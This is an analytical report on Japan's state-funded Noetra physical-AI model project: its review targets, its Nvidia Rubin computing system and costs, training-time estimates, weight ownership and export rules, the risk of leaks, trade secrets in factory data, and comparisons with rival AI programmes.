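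METI plans to judge the joint research partly by counting papers accepted at major AI and robotics conferences. It wants 30 for fiscal 2026 and 60 for fiscal 2028, with three for each research theme. The first target is demanding because NEDO planned to sign the contract only about seven months before fiscal 2026 ends. Most papers accepted by then would have to come from work already well advanced. The count is some indication of the research's quality, but a paper can be accepted without improving Noetra's model.

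### Why do the targets contain no scores?

NEDO says in its basic plan that AI is changing quickly and that there is no established measure of multimodal performance. It plans to update the goals every year to keep them in line with international practice.

Rapid change is a good reason not to fix one score for five years, but NEDO's claim that measures are missing is only partly convincing. Researchers already widely use tests that ask models questions about images and videos. It is much harder to measure whether a model can predict friction or help many different robots, so NEDO's argument applies best to the final stage.

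NEDO could also have set a relative target, which rises as other models improve. In its February call for robot models, it suggested that applicants promise to reach a certain percentage of the world's best performance. For Noetra, it could have required a model at least as good as the best open model on the day of the review.

NEDO judged applicants partly on their numerical goals, so target scores for Noetra probably exist, but NEDO has not published them. It has sought a contractor to help it and METI draft the tests and required levels for the yearly reviews, including measures of environmental performance. The contractor is also asked to prepare alternative plans, on the assumption that the model's architecture will change.

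METI's evaluation plan does set some numerical targets besides the number of papers:

- Noetra is to provide the weights of at least one model in every fiscal year from 2026 to 2030.
- By fiscal 2030, at least 80 percent of the Japanese companies that work on physical AI with certain state support are to use the project's model.

The target of releasing a model each year will be easy to check, but it doesn't measure quality. The 80 percent target is less ambitious than it sounds because it covers only companies with state support, and a company counts as a user if it either builds a specialised model on Noetra's model or trains its own with synthetic data from Noetra's.

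The government can also influence the result. The February call requires subsidised developers to follow METI's and NEDO's instructions, where necessary, on which base model to use and which models to use for producing synthetic data. There may be good reasons for this, such as security or licensing, and there is no evidence that officials have told anyone to use Noetra's model. But if later programmes have the same condition, METI could reach 80 percent by instructing subsidised companies to use the model, even if they preferred another. Voluntary use by unsubsidised companies would be better evidence of success.

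The lack of scores matters most for NEDO's 2029 target. As written, it requires a model that can recognise and reason about text, images, video and sound, and can produce useful training data. Qwen3-Omni, an open model Alibaba released in September 2025, already takes in all four kinds of input, so Noetra could meet much of the target with a model that companies would consider outdated. The yearly reviewers can prevent this by comparing Noetra's model with current alternatives. They will test the models whose weights Noetra provides to Japanese developers, so a stronger private version wouldn't count.

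METI has promised to publish the results of the reviews, but to judge the project fairly, outsiders would also need to know the tests and the required results before each review. If METI chooses the tests only after seeing the model, good results won't prove much. For the final model, the tests should include physical work. Reviewers could, for example, give a robot 100 unfamiliar parts and count how many it picks correctly when it runs Noetra's model and when it runs the best open alternative. They could also measure how much time and electricity the robot needs with each model.

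### Who set the "trillion-parameter" goal?

In April, SiliconANGLE reported that building a model with a trillion parameters was the new company's "single goal", but no official document or statement from Noetra confirms that size. The article drew on a report by Nikkei Asia but did not attribute the number to any named person. Noetra did not mention a size in its July announcement, and NEDO's basic plan doesn't set one.

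In July, the business news site Verdict used a similar phrase in a different sense, reporting that Noetra's planned computer would support the training of "trillion-parameter-scale" models. Here the phrase describes the computer's capacity, and Noetra may use the computer for smaller models.

A trillion parameters would still be a plausible size for the largest version. The Preferred Elements project included a trial run of pretraining a language model that big, so some of Noetra's engineers may have relevant experience. But at two bytes each, the usual format in training, a trillion weights take up about 2,000 gigabytes. Compressed to half a byte each, they would still need 500 gigabytes. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a powerful computer made for robots, has 128 gigabytes of memory, so the factory's robot would need a smaller model or a connection to a server.

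Preferred Networks' attempts to match models ten times larger suggest that size is also a poor measure of quality. Noetra could train one very large model mainly to produce data and teach smaller models, which would fit NEDO's 2029 target well.

### Has Noetra released a model?

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that Noetra has released a model. That doesn't mean the project is late, since Noetra announced the start of full-scale development only in July and, under METI's yearly target, has until March 31, 2027 to provide the first weights.

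Noetra has said it will release models in stages, depending on its research progress and how people can use them in practice. The first could be quite small, since METI requires only one model a year and sets no minimum size.

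## Which computers will train the model, and who supplies them?

Noetra will train its first models on computers that other companies run in Japan. It plans to train the later ones on its own system of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which it expects to open in June 2028. The site has not been officially confirmed, and the price is not public. The system should be fast enough to train a very large model in weeks, so the late opening date and the shortage of robot data are probably bigger obstacles than the number of chips.

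### 27,500 chips in 382 racks

In its July announcement, Nvidia (2026) listed 27,500 Rubin GPUs and 13,750 Vera CPUs, general-purpose processors that support the GPUs. The chips go into Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, which each hold 72 GPUs with connections fast enough for them to work almost as one machine. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* reports 382 racks, which is consistent with the GPU total. Nvidia also supplies the network between the racks and the reference design for the whole data centre.

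The data centre will have a capacity of 140 megawatts, or about 5 kilowatts per GPU, including the other processors, the network and the cooling. Running at full capacity all year, it would use about 1.2 terawatt-hours of electricity, as much as roughly 300,000 Japanese households. At an assumed 20 yen per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about 25 billion yen a year. From the data centre's opening until the project ends in March 2031, the electricity would cost about 70 billion yen, more than a tenth of the money expected after the first year. Actual use should be somewhat lower, because data centres rarely run at full capacity.

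The system would cause about half a million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, at about 0.42 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, roughly Japan's recent average. That is less than 1 percent of the annual emissions saving METI hopes to get from AI by 2035. Reviewers still have a reason to count these emissions, because the first year's money comes from Japan's green transition bonds, according to The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots*.

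Tom's Hardware estimates that the hardware will cost $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion (very roughly 305 billion to 435 billion yen). The chips could therefore take up most of the first-year budget or exceed it. IDC also believes that most of the first-year money is for building infrastructure, and calculates that the sum equals more than half of Japan's AI infrastructure market in 2025.

### Is the site in Sakai, and who will own the chips?

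Only 台灣產經新聞網 has placed the system in Sakai. Neither Nvidia nor Noetra named a site in July. Even if Sakai is correct, it is unclear which building would house the system, because at least two of Noetra's investors have links to data centres there.

SoftBank Corp.'s site is the better fit. SoftBank (2024) announced a plan to turn part of Sharp's former LCD panel plant into a data centre of more than 150 megawatts. It bought the site in March 2025 for about 100 billion yen and intends to finish the data centre in fiscal 2027, according to *SoftBank*, an entry in Baxtel's data centre directory. The telecommunications company KDDI, whose research subsidiary has invested in Noetra, also runs a data centre in Sakai. クラウド Watch's *KDDI、大阪堺データセンターの推論環境にAIモデルを拡充、2027年度には「NVIDIA HGX Rubin NVL8」を導入* (2026) reported that KDDI will install Rubin chips there in fiscal 2027, but these are smaller eight-GPU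 systems for running finished models.

Noetra's schedule also suggests that it will use an existing site. The company wants to start construction in April 2027 and open 14 months later, which would be very fast for a 140-megawatt data centre on empty land with a new grid connection. A former panel factory already has large buildings and a heavy-duty power supply.

The main reason to doubt that Noetra will use SoftBank Corp.'s Sakai site, a former Sharp plant, is power. SoftBank Corp. planned to expand the site to 250 megawatts by 2028, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SoftBank Acquires Sharp Factory to Establish OpenAI Collaboration Hub in Japan*. Noetra would take more than half of that, and SoftBank Corp. bought the site partly for its work with OpenAI. Sakai is still plausible, but it needs confirmation from Noetra or METI. If the system goes there, SoftBank Corp. will be the landlord,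 with the commercial interest described earlier.

Reports disagree about who is buying the chips. *Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots* names Japan as the buyer, while Hüseynzadə (2026), in *Japan buys 27,500 Nvidia Rubin processors*, wrote that Noetra had already ordered them. Both could be right, because equipment that Noetra buys with project money belongs to NEDO. The state will therefore almost certainly bear the loss in value as the chips age. Whether anyone has signed a binding order is less certain, since Noetra said in July only that it "plans to build" the system.

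### Why does training need so many linked chips?

One reason is memory. To train a model, a computer has to store each weight, the latest correction to it and running averages of earlier corrections. With common methods this takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 16,000 gigabytes for a model with a trillion weights. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes, so training the model would take at least 56 GPUs. A single rack of 72 could just about hold it.

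The other reason is time. One rack would need more than 13 years for the training run in the estimate below. Developers therefore spread the work over many racks:

1. They put a copy of the model on each group of chips.
2. Each group works through different examples and calculates how the weights should change.
3. The groups exchange their corrections over the network and average them.
4. Every group updates its copy, so that all the copies are identical again, and the next round begins.

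A large training run repeats this many thousands of times. In every round the faster chips wait for the slowest one, so one bad cable can hold up thousands of GPUs. The network is therefore very important, and 27,500 chips in scattered data centres would be much less useful for one large run.

Breakdowns are also routine at this size. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on as many as 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, Noetra would have one every two hours. Engineers save the weights often so they can restart from the last saved copy.

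### How long would one training run take?

A standard rule of thumb gives the approximate time for a language model:

training time = 6 × parameters × tokens ÷ calculations per second

The six is the approximate number of calculations for each weight and token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more.

Noetra has not announced the size of its models or its training data, so the following estimate is only an example. It assumes that:

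- The model has 1 trillion parameters and uses all of them for every token.
- The training data contain 20 trillion tokens. Twenty tokens per parameter is a common rule of thumb.
- ABCI 3.0, AIST's current AI computer, has a theoretical peak of about 12 exaflops, or 12 quintillion calculations a second. It has 6,128 Nvidia H200 GPUs, each capable of about 2 quadrillion a second in FP8, a compact number format.
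- The new system has 30 times that peak, or 360 exaflops. IDC's comparison is "at least 30 times", so this is the low end.
- Noetra achieves 30 percent of the peak, or 108 exaflops, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other.
- The whole system works on this one run without long interruptions.

The run would take 6 × 1 trillion × 20 trillion calculations, or 1.2 × 10²⁶. Dividing by 1.08 × 10²⁰ calculations a second gives about 1.1 million seconds, or 13 days. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

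| Change to the example | Days of training |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| 20 percent of peak speed instead of 30 | 19 |
| Only a quarter of the chips | 51 |
| 100 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion | 64 |
| A quarter of the chips and 100 trillion tokens | 257 |
| All of ABCI 3.0 instead of the new system | 386 |

Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which would shorten the training run. NVIDIA (2026) claimed at the January launch of its Rubin platform that training such models would take a quarter as many GPUs as on the previous generation, Blackwell.

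But the final run is only part of the work. Developers first test designs and data mixtures on smaller models, and some large runs fail. Afterwards, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data also take a lot of computing. Realistically, each major model would therefore occupy the system for months. ABCI 3.0 could not do the same work within a year, even if AIST turned away all its other users.

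By the same arithmetic, robot data are scarce, and Noetra will run out of factory recordings long before it runs out of computing power. At two pictures a second, the rate used earlier for video, the roughly 32,000 hours of GENIAC recordings would produce about 240 billion tokens. The example model could go through all of them once in less than four hours.

### Rented computers until 2028

Noetra has not named the Japanese providers whose computers it will use until June 2028, but there are several candidates:

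- In May, SoftBank (2026) announced that it would open a cloud service for training and running AI within Japan in October.
- Sakura Internet rents out GPUs for AI development. In 2024, NVIDIA reported that the company intended to offer about 10,800 of them.
- AIST could provide time on ABCI 3.0.

These should be enough for the first model. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data needs a twentieth of the computation in the example above. With 4,000 GPUs like those in ABCI 3.0, again running at 30 percent of peak speed, the main run would take about 29 days. Tamba has said the company plans to release a model by March 2027, and a shortage of chips shouldn't prevent that.

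All three candidates use Nvidia GPUs, so Noetra's dependence on Nvidia does not start in 2028. It probably exists already.

### Ten months before the 2029 deadline

The new system opens in fiscal 2028, the project's third year. If it opens on the first day of June, Noetra will have ten months until its target for the omni-modal model at the end of March 2029. A tight but reasonable schedule might look like this:

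- two months to test the system and run small experiments
- three months for the main training, including restarts
- two months for instruction tuning and reinforcement learning
- two months for testing and preparing the release

That leaves one month to spare. If construction finished three months late, Noetra would have to shorten one of these steps or train a smaller model.

Noetra can lower this risk by starting to train the omni-modal model on rented computers and moving the weights to the new system partway through. This is fairly easy between two Nvidia systems because their software is largely the same. Noetra would then use the new system to finish training the 2029 model, but the system would contribute mainly to the final model, for which Noetra has almost three years.

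The chips will also no longer be new. Nvidia's customers were already using Rubin in 2026. In July, Nvidia reported that the French developer Mistral was expanding its capacity with thousands of Vera Rubin GPUs. Nvidia has announced a later generation, Feynman, for 2028. Noetra's system will still be very powerful by Japanese standards, but some foreign developers will have had two years' experience with the same hardware and may be replacing it. Noetra has not said whether its arrangement with Nvidia lets it switch to a newer chip before delivery.

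### Does relying on Nvidia defeat the purpose?

The Next Web criticised Japan for handing "the entire stack to a single American vendor", and described the result as owning the models while renting the silicon. "Renting" is the wrong word if the state owns the chips, but the criticism is otherwise fair for the hardware. It is weaker for the other parts of the project:

| Part | Main supplier | What Japan would control |
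|---|---|---|
| Chips and network | Nvidia | The equipment after delivery, but not spare parts or later generations |
| Software | Nvidia for the layer closest to the chips, with open tools above it | Noetra's own training programs |
| Model | Noetra | The weights and their release |
| Data | Japanese companies, public sources and simulations | The field data, if the contracts protect them |

Japan's chip supply is most at risk before the racks arrive, when the US government could block the export or Nvidia could serve larger customers first. A ban on exports to an ally seems unlikely, though the June order against Anthropic showed that Washington is willing to use such powers without exempting allies. After delivery, losing access to new chips would reduce Noetra's computing power only gradually. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year and Noetra could get no replacements, about 86 percent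 would still work after three years. Japan could finish a model under those conditions, but it would struggle to build the next one.

**Software.** Programs for Nvidia's GPUs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which officially runs only on its chips. Most AI developers work mainly in PyTorch, an open-source tool that also supports other makers' chips. Switching to those chips would still take a lot of work, because many parts of a program that trains a model on thousands of GPUs are tuned for one type of hardware. Noetra would probably need months to rewrite and test those parts.

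**Models.** The weights give Japan the most independence, because engineers can convert them to run on another company's chips. But Nvidia competes for the same users, offering its Nemotron, Cosmos and Isaac GR00T models to the Japanese companies that will receive Noetra's weights. If Noetra also used Cosmos to generate training videos, mistakes in how Cosmos represents friction or the weight of objects could pass into Noetra's model.

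Buying Nvidia's chips does not give Nvidia access to the recordings Noetra processes on them, so the choice of chip makes little difference to NEDO's aim of protecting field data.

IDC places the arrangement "between full independence and outright subordination". In its view, Japan has given Nvidia control over computing while trying to keep ownership of the field data and the models built from them. IDC warns that using Nvidia's technology could deepen Japan's dependence, but it considers dependence less important than whether Noetra can produce something usable. That ranking makes sense, although the two questions are harder to separate than IDC suggests. With a single supplier for chips, network and data centre design, one late delivery could delay the whole project.

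Nvidia presents its role as support for Japanese independence. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued at the July launch that Japan's factory know-how is a national asset. "Japan should not outsource its national intellectual capital," he said, according to GENIAC, and he urged the country to build and run its own AI. This is a good argument for keeping data and models in Japan, but he did not extend it to chips, where it would favour a Japanese competitor to Nvidia. He also has an obvious commercial interest, and said on the same visit that Japan would need far more data centres and power grids.

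Japan had few alternatives for a system of this size in 2028. Preferred Networks designs its own AI chips, called MN-Core, but no Japanese company could realistically supply a replacement for 27,500 Rubin GPUs by then. The other established options, such as AMD's GPUs and Google's TPUs, are also American. Adding one of them would have protected Noetra from Nvidia's delays and prices, but not from US export controls. Noetra would also have had to maintain two versions of the training software.

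Dependence on Nvidia therefore weakens Japan's ability to train future models much more than its ability to keep using the ones it has. NEDO could cheaply check whether Japan can keep using its models without Nvidia by asking Noetra, at each yearly review, to run its latest model on another maker's chips.

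## Who will own the model and the factory data, and who may use them?

NEDO will own most of the intellectual property from Noetra's work, and it expects Noetra to release the weights to companies in Japan. There is no public licence or price, so the practical limits on using the model are still unknown. The rules for factory data are even less clear, and they may matter more because Noetra can't get the most useful recordings without the consent of companies that compete with one another.

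### Why won't Noetra keep its inventions?

Japan normally lets contractors keep what they invent with public money. The rule follows the American Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 and is now Article 17 of Japan's Industrial Technology Enhancement Act. According to NEDO's intellectual property policy (2024), it aims to stimulate research and help companies use the results efficiently. In return, contractors must report their inventions and let the state use them for free when the public interest requires it. If they leave an invention idle for a long time without good reason, the state can make them license it to others.

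NEDO set this rule aside for the development track. It argued in its guidelines for applicants that the model would be most useful as infrastructure shared by many companies in Japan, rather than as one company's exclusive product. NEDO kept the normal rule for the exploratory track, where it wants researchers to follow their own ideas and put the results to use quickly.

The exception makes sense because the state is paying for the work, and Noetra's shareholders could otherwise decide who gets the model. NEDO could have let Noetra keep the rights and required it to license them to everyone, with much the same effect, but public ownership protects users better if Noetra goes bankrupt or another company buys it.

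Disputes could arise over which track an invention belongs to. Okanohara, for example, has a leading role in both. If his team finds a new training method, AIST or a partner institution keeps the patent if the work was done under AIST's contract, but the patent goes to NEDO if it was done under Noetra's. Noetra will therefore need an agreement that lets users of its weights benefit from AIST's patents too. Under NEDO's general policy, project participants should settle such questions before they sign, but the policy applies only to the exploratory track.

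### What NEDO gets, and what Noetra can get back

Under NEDO's special terms for the development track, dated May 15, 2026, Noetra transfers its rights free of charge. The timing depends on the type of result:

- **Patents:** Noetra applies in its own name and hands over the patent after registration, unless NEDO asks for it earlier.
- **Software, databases and manuals:** the copyright passes to NEDO when it receives Noetra's notice of the work.
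- **Know-how:** NEDO chooses which technical information to take over, after consulting Noetra.

But the terms also offer an exclusive "priority" licence. It normally lasts five years, or longer if the holder needs more time to recover an investment and NEDO agrees. The inventor's employer can apply for it or name another company to receive it. While it runs, NEDO can't license the same patent or program to anyone new. The holder pays the upkeep costs and must try to put the invention to use soon.

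This fits badly with NEDO's reason for owning the rights. Noetra could name one of its shareholders, which would then have exclusive use of an invention the state paid for. NEDO can refuse if the plan would not benefit the economy and the public, or if the applicant could not carry it out. An exclusive licence might be harmless for a side invention, such as a better way to cool server racks, but NEDO should rule it out for anything a company needs to run or adapt the model.

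The terms don't mention the model's weights. Copyright may not cover them, because it protects creative expression and a computer calculates the weights automatically. They fit better under know-how, which the terms of another NEDO programme define as technical information that can be kept secret and has financial value. But Noetra's know-how passes to NEDO only if NEDO designates it, and weights that thousands of people have downloaded are no longer secret. NEDO could solve this by adding a clause that names the weights and assigns the rights to each version.

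### What does "within Japan" mean?

Noetra will make the trained weights public "within Japan", starting before the project ends, according to NEDO's summary of the winning proposal. Noetra has promised to make its models available "externally" in stages, without mentioning a national limit. Nvidia went further, calling the planned models "open" in a Japanese announcement quoted by the blogger 今泉 (2026) in *【ジェンスン・フアン×赤澤経産相】日本のフィジカルAIを背負って立つNoetra（ノエトラ）とは何をする会社なのか*.

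The limit probably applies to who can get the weights from Noetra, not to where they may take them. Akazawa expects some Japanese users to do business overseas with the model. A Japanese robot maker might sell a German factory a robot with an adapted version installed, and the weights would leave Japan inside the robot. A licence that forbade this would make the model nearly useless to an industry for which the government wants 30 percent of the world market.

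It is also unclear whether the Japanese subsidiary of a foreign company could get the weights, or whether a Japanese company could publish its own adapted version. The second question matters more, because if the licence allows publication, anyone in the world could soon download a model closely based on Noetra's.

The price of using the model is also unknown. Publicly released weights are usually free to download, but Noetra could still charge for technical support or for running the model. NEDO's special terms mention royalties only for contractors that want to use rights they have transferred. Noetra may therefore have to pay NEDO to use its own inventions, though NEDO could agree to reduce the fee.

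LLM-jp-4, another Japanese model, has a much simpler licence. The National Institute of Informatics trained it from scratch and released it under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use anywhere. The institute also published the training text and development methods, according to a results summary from ABCI, AIST's computing service.

The main argument for limiting who may use the model is that Japanese taxpayers should not pay for a model that helps Chinese or American robot makers. This argument is weak for Noetra's first model, which only has to match open models that those companies can already download. It is stronger for the final model, if training on Japanese factory data gives it abilities that no other model has. Noetra could reasonably release the early models to everyone and restrict only the later ones.

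### When would sending the weights abroad need a permit?

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act controls technology as well as goods. 台灣產經新聞網 reported that Noetra will open its models to Japanese companies in line with a revised version of this law. As NEDO explained to applicants, a company may need a permit from METI in two cases:

- The technology is on the government's control list because it exceeds certain specifications.
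- The technology is not on the list, but someone might use it for military purposes.

NEDO did not explain how officials would classify a foundation model's weights. They could set a threshold for the computing used in training, as the United States did in January 2025, when it introduced a licence requirement for exporting unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. It dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. The example training run in the previous section, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations, would have been just above the threshold.

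A transfer within Japan can count as an export if the recipient is under strong foreign influence. The law applies to training courses and joint research as well as files. Two of the exploratory track's five research directors work at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, so Noetra would have to check whether it needed a permit before sending them unreleased weights. NEDO can cancel all or part of a contract if a contractor breaks these rules.

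Limiting the release to Japan could create more legal work. Japanese rules generally don't require a permit for technology that is already public or is being provided to make it public. A model that anyone could download would probably qualify for this exemption, but one limited to Japanese companies might not. The robot maker with a German customer might then need to check whether each sale requires a permit.

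### Could hundreds of companies keep the weights in Japan?

The model's owner probably couldn't keep it to itself for long, because the files are small enough to copy and carry away. A model with 8 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. Even a compressed model with a trillion weights would fit on a portable drive.

If each company has the same small chance p of leaking the weights in a year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak among n companies in t years is:

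1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

With p at half a percent, which is only an assumption, the result is:

| Companies with the weights | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 26% |
| 200 | 63% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99% | almost 100% |

Models shared with outsiders have leaked before. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted them on a public forum about a week later. In January 2024, an employee of a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. Mistral had watermarked that copy, which can help trace a leak but can't undo it.

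A limit would still make large foreign companies hesitate to build a product on leaked weights, because they could face a lawsuit and their customers might ask where the model came from. Japan's unfair competition law also protects some data that a business supplies only to selected users, which might include the weights. But the law would be hard to enforce abroad, and a competitor that studied the model in private would probably never be caught. Noetra should assume that foreign developers will eventually get every model it releases widely, and shouldn't train those models on anything that must stay secret.

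### What a vibration recording gives away

In its April evaluation plan, METI argued that physical AI needs kinds of data that are scarce on the web, such as data on wear and heat. Factories have such data, but the details that make it useful for training can also make it a trade secret.

Suppose two competing machine-tool makers, A and B, each receive a request from Noetra for vibration recordings of worn cutting tools. The spindle of A's machine turns 12,000 times a minute, or 200 times a second, and holds a cutter with four teeth. The teeth strike the metal 800 times a second, so the recording has a strong vibration at 800 hertz. If one tooth chips, it cuts less than the others on every turn, and a vibration at 200 hertz grows. A model could learn to recognize this change and warn of the damage.

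B's engineers could also use the recording. They would learn the spindle speed and the number of teeth from the two frequencies. Other frequencies would help them estimate how stiff A's machine is and when it starts to shake. With enough recordings, they could work out cutting settings that A had spent years finding. Deleting A's name from the files would not help much, because B knows its competitors' machines well.

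A may not even be free to share the recordings. Many of them come from customers' factories and could reveal how those customers make their parts, so A would need permission. Ownership under Japan's civil code applies to physical things, so nobody owns the data the way A owns a machine. Contracts and trade secret law determine who may use a recording. Trade secret law protects useful information only if it is not publicly known and its holder keeps it secret, so A could lose the protection by sending files to Noetra without a confidentiality agreement.

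A should also avoid becoming a subcontractor. NEDO's special terms require Noetra to pass the ownership rules on to its subcontractors, so know-how A develops for the project could go to NEDO. A's existing recordings would be safer under a separate contract that limits what Noetra may do with them.

### From A's factory to the shared model

A would first want to know where Noetra will store the recordings. Until 2028, the recordings would be on other companies' computers. 台灣產經新聞網 reported that companies will be able to train on factory data in a closed environment in Japan, but no official document confirms this. Such an environment would keep outsiders away from the data, but A worries more about B.

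Access is harder to control because many of Noetra's engineers are on loan from its shareholders. An engineer from B could see A's recordings and later return to B. A could ask Noetra to keep such engineers away from the raw files, log every access and pay a penalty for violations. In its call, NEDO required applicants to describe how they manage information and guard against technology leaks. It also applies its general data management policy to the project. But there are no public rules for protecting one investor's data from another.

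A could also keep the recordings in its own building, calculate the corrections to the weights there, and send Noetra only the corrections, a method called federated learning. It works better for adapting a finished model than for training a large one, which needs thousands of closely linked chips. The corrections can still reveal something about the recordings.

Once Noetra has trained the model, B could learn something about the files without having them, because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. In 2021, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini recovered more than 600 memorised passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, including names and phone numbers. Vibration data may behave differently from text, but B could ask a model that generates sound to produce the noise of A's machine with a worn tool. If B had one of A's recordings, B could also test whether Noetra had used it by checking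 whether the model predicts the recording unusually well.

With the weights on its own computers, B could make millions of attempts without anyone noticing. If Noetra offered the model only as an online service, it could at least limit and log the requests. Releasing the weights is the project's main benefit for users, but it makes it harder to protect the companies that supply the data.

Noetra can reduce the risk by removing duplicate recordings, since models memorise repeated data more easily. A stricter method is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training. It guarantees that including or removing one recording changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where the developer chooses ε. For ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so the model reveals very little about that recording. But if company A supplies 100 recordings, the factor for all of them together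 rises to e^10, or about 22,000. Noetra could instead protect each company's data as a single unit, but with only a few dozen companies, the noise needed would probably prevent the model from learning most of what it otherwise could.

### Will companies hand over their core data?

IDC doubts that companies will share their confidential factory data, and considers their willingness to do so decisive for the project. It argues that companies need rules on storage, access and protection before they put this data in the same place as their competitors' data. IDC expects the project to have limited impact if companies hold back their most important recordings.

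Even good rules might not be enough, because the promise of wide access weakens the incentive to contribute. Suppose each maker's recordings would improve the shared model by an amount worth 300 million yen to A and the same to B, but sharing them would cost the contributor 400 million yen in lost secrets. The gains and losses, in millions of yen, would be:

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
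| A shares | A +200, B +200 | A −100, B +300 |
| A withholds | A +300, B −100 | A 0, B 0 |

A and B are each 100 million yen better off withholding their data, whatever the other does. Both therefore withhold it, although both would gain if they both shared. Noetra can't solve this by excluding companies that contribute nothing, because NEDO wants the weights to be widely available. Noetra could instead pay for recordings, give contributors early access or reduce the cost of sharing by protecting the data better.

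A also has the easy alternative of adapting the released model in private. NEDO accepted a similar arrangement in an earlier project, in which the Japanese company ABEJA publishes a model and its development know-how but keeps the versions trained on company data private.

Noetra can build its reasoning model without any vibration recordings, and A can add its own later, so IDC goes too far when it writes that the foundation "only works" once the 44 companies bring their field data. IDC's doubt is more serious for the final model. If the best recordings stay in private versions, the shared model will have to learn about the physical world mostly from video and simulations, which developers abroad also have, and from whatever data companies are willing to share.

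The state can pay companies to record new data for sharing, which is easier than persuading them to release data they already keep secret. GENIAC reported that 22 companies from its data projects took part in the July workshop with Noetra and AIST. FANUC and Yaskawa, which compete in industrial robots, are both contributing to one of GENIAC's planned datasets. This dataset covers fine manual work, which probably reveals less about their products than recordings from inside their machines would and is therefore easier to share. But a model can't learn from it to recognize the sound of a worn cutting tool.

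## How does the project compare with its rivals?

Japan is spending far less on AI than the big American technology companies, but its first-year budget is large for a single research project and several times the whole budget of South Korea's current national model programme. Performance is harder to compare because Noetra has no model to test. The Japanese language models its leaders built earlier seem well behind the best American and Chinese ones, and rival developers of robot AI have already published results from real machines.

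### How much is 387.3 billion yen?

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's October article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. The total is up to $740 billion. At that rate, the four companies would spend the project's first-year budget of $2.4 billion about every 28 hours, and its expected five-year total every three days.

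However, the two kinds of spending cover different things. Cloud companies build data centres around the world, which they rent to other businesses or use to run their own search, advertising and chatbots. Amazon's figure also includes warehouses. Much of this equipment earns money as soon as it starts running, and only part of it trains new models. The Japanese budget pays for one research project that has no customers yet. It also has to cover salaries and rented computers, which companies usually count as running costs.

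A fairer comparison is with one developer's research spending. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, mostly for experiments rather than the final training of released models. The project's first-year budget is about half that. The real gap is wider, because OpenAI has grown a great deal since 2024 and Japan's payments will probably fall after the first year, but it is still far smaller than the 300 to 1 gap in capital spending.

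In Japan, the closest comparison is Rapidus, a chipmaker that aims to mass-produce advanced 2-nanometre chips from fiscal 2027. State support for Rapidus since fiscal 2022 will total up to 2.454 trillion yen, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* (2026). If the AI project received the full 1 trillion yen, it would get about 40 percent as much state support as Rapidus, with both totals covering five budget years. Rapidus needs more because it is building a factory. The repeated aid to Rapidus suggests that the Japanese government is willing to keep adding money once it has chosen a national champion.

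IDC expects Japanese sales of commercial humanoid robots to grow from 14.2 billion yen in 2027 to over 47 billion in 2030. The project's first-year budget is about eight times the 2030 figure. Humanoids are only a small part of robotics, but the comparison shows how far the state is investing ahead of demand.

### Where do Japan's own language models stand?

The people who built SoftBank's Sarashina and Preferred Networks' PLaMo now lead Noetra's work, so these models are the best guide to what the company can do at the start.

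In November 2024, SB Intuitions, SoftBank Corp.'s language model subsidiary, released a Sarashina model with 400 billion parameters, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of them for each token. SB Intuitions (2024) reported the best results in several Japanese tests, which it ran itself. The company also built a version with 460 billion parameters and applied what it learned to Sarashina mini, a lighter model that SoftBank (2025) offered to companies from November 2025. SoftBank (2026) planned further Sarashina services for companies and local governments from June 2026. In a recruitment notice for students, SB Intuitions (2026) praised the Japanese of its newest series, Sarashina3, but gave no size or scores.

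PLaMo 3.0 Prime is newer and probably much smaller. Imamura's *PLaMo 3.0 Prime β版をリリースしました* reports that Preferred Networks redesigned the architecture and repeated the pretraining from zero, and calls the result Japan's first reasoning model trained from scratch. Preferred Networks based the March 2026 test version on models with 2, 8 and 31 billion parameters from joint research with NICT, Japan's state institute for communications research. NICT separately trained a Japanese model with 208 billion parameters from scratch, so some people in Japan with this experience work for organizations other than Noetra's founders and investors.

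Preferred Networks released the finished PLaMo 3.0 Prime on June 22, 2026, without publishing its weights. *I tried PLaMo 3.0 Prime* (Morishige, 2026) lists four rivals in the same price range: Qwen3.6-27B, gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, all small or cheap models from Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic. Preferred Networks reports that PLaMo matches or beats them in instruction following, dialogue, software tool use and medical questions.

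Morishige, an engineer at the IT company Classmethod, tried the model for a day but didn't repeat those tests. With its reasoning mode off, PLaMo wrote a short program that would have crashed at the first call. It avoided the mistake with reasoning on, but took 91 seconds instead of 27. One attempt in each mode proves little, but the results suggest that the model is usable, though it makes basic errors when it answers quickly.

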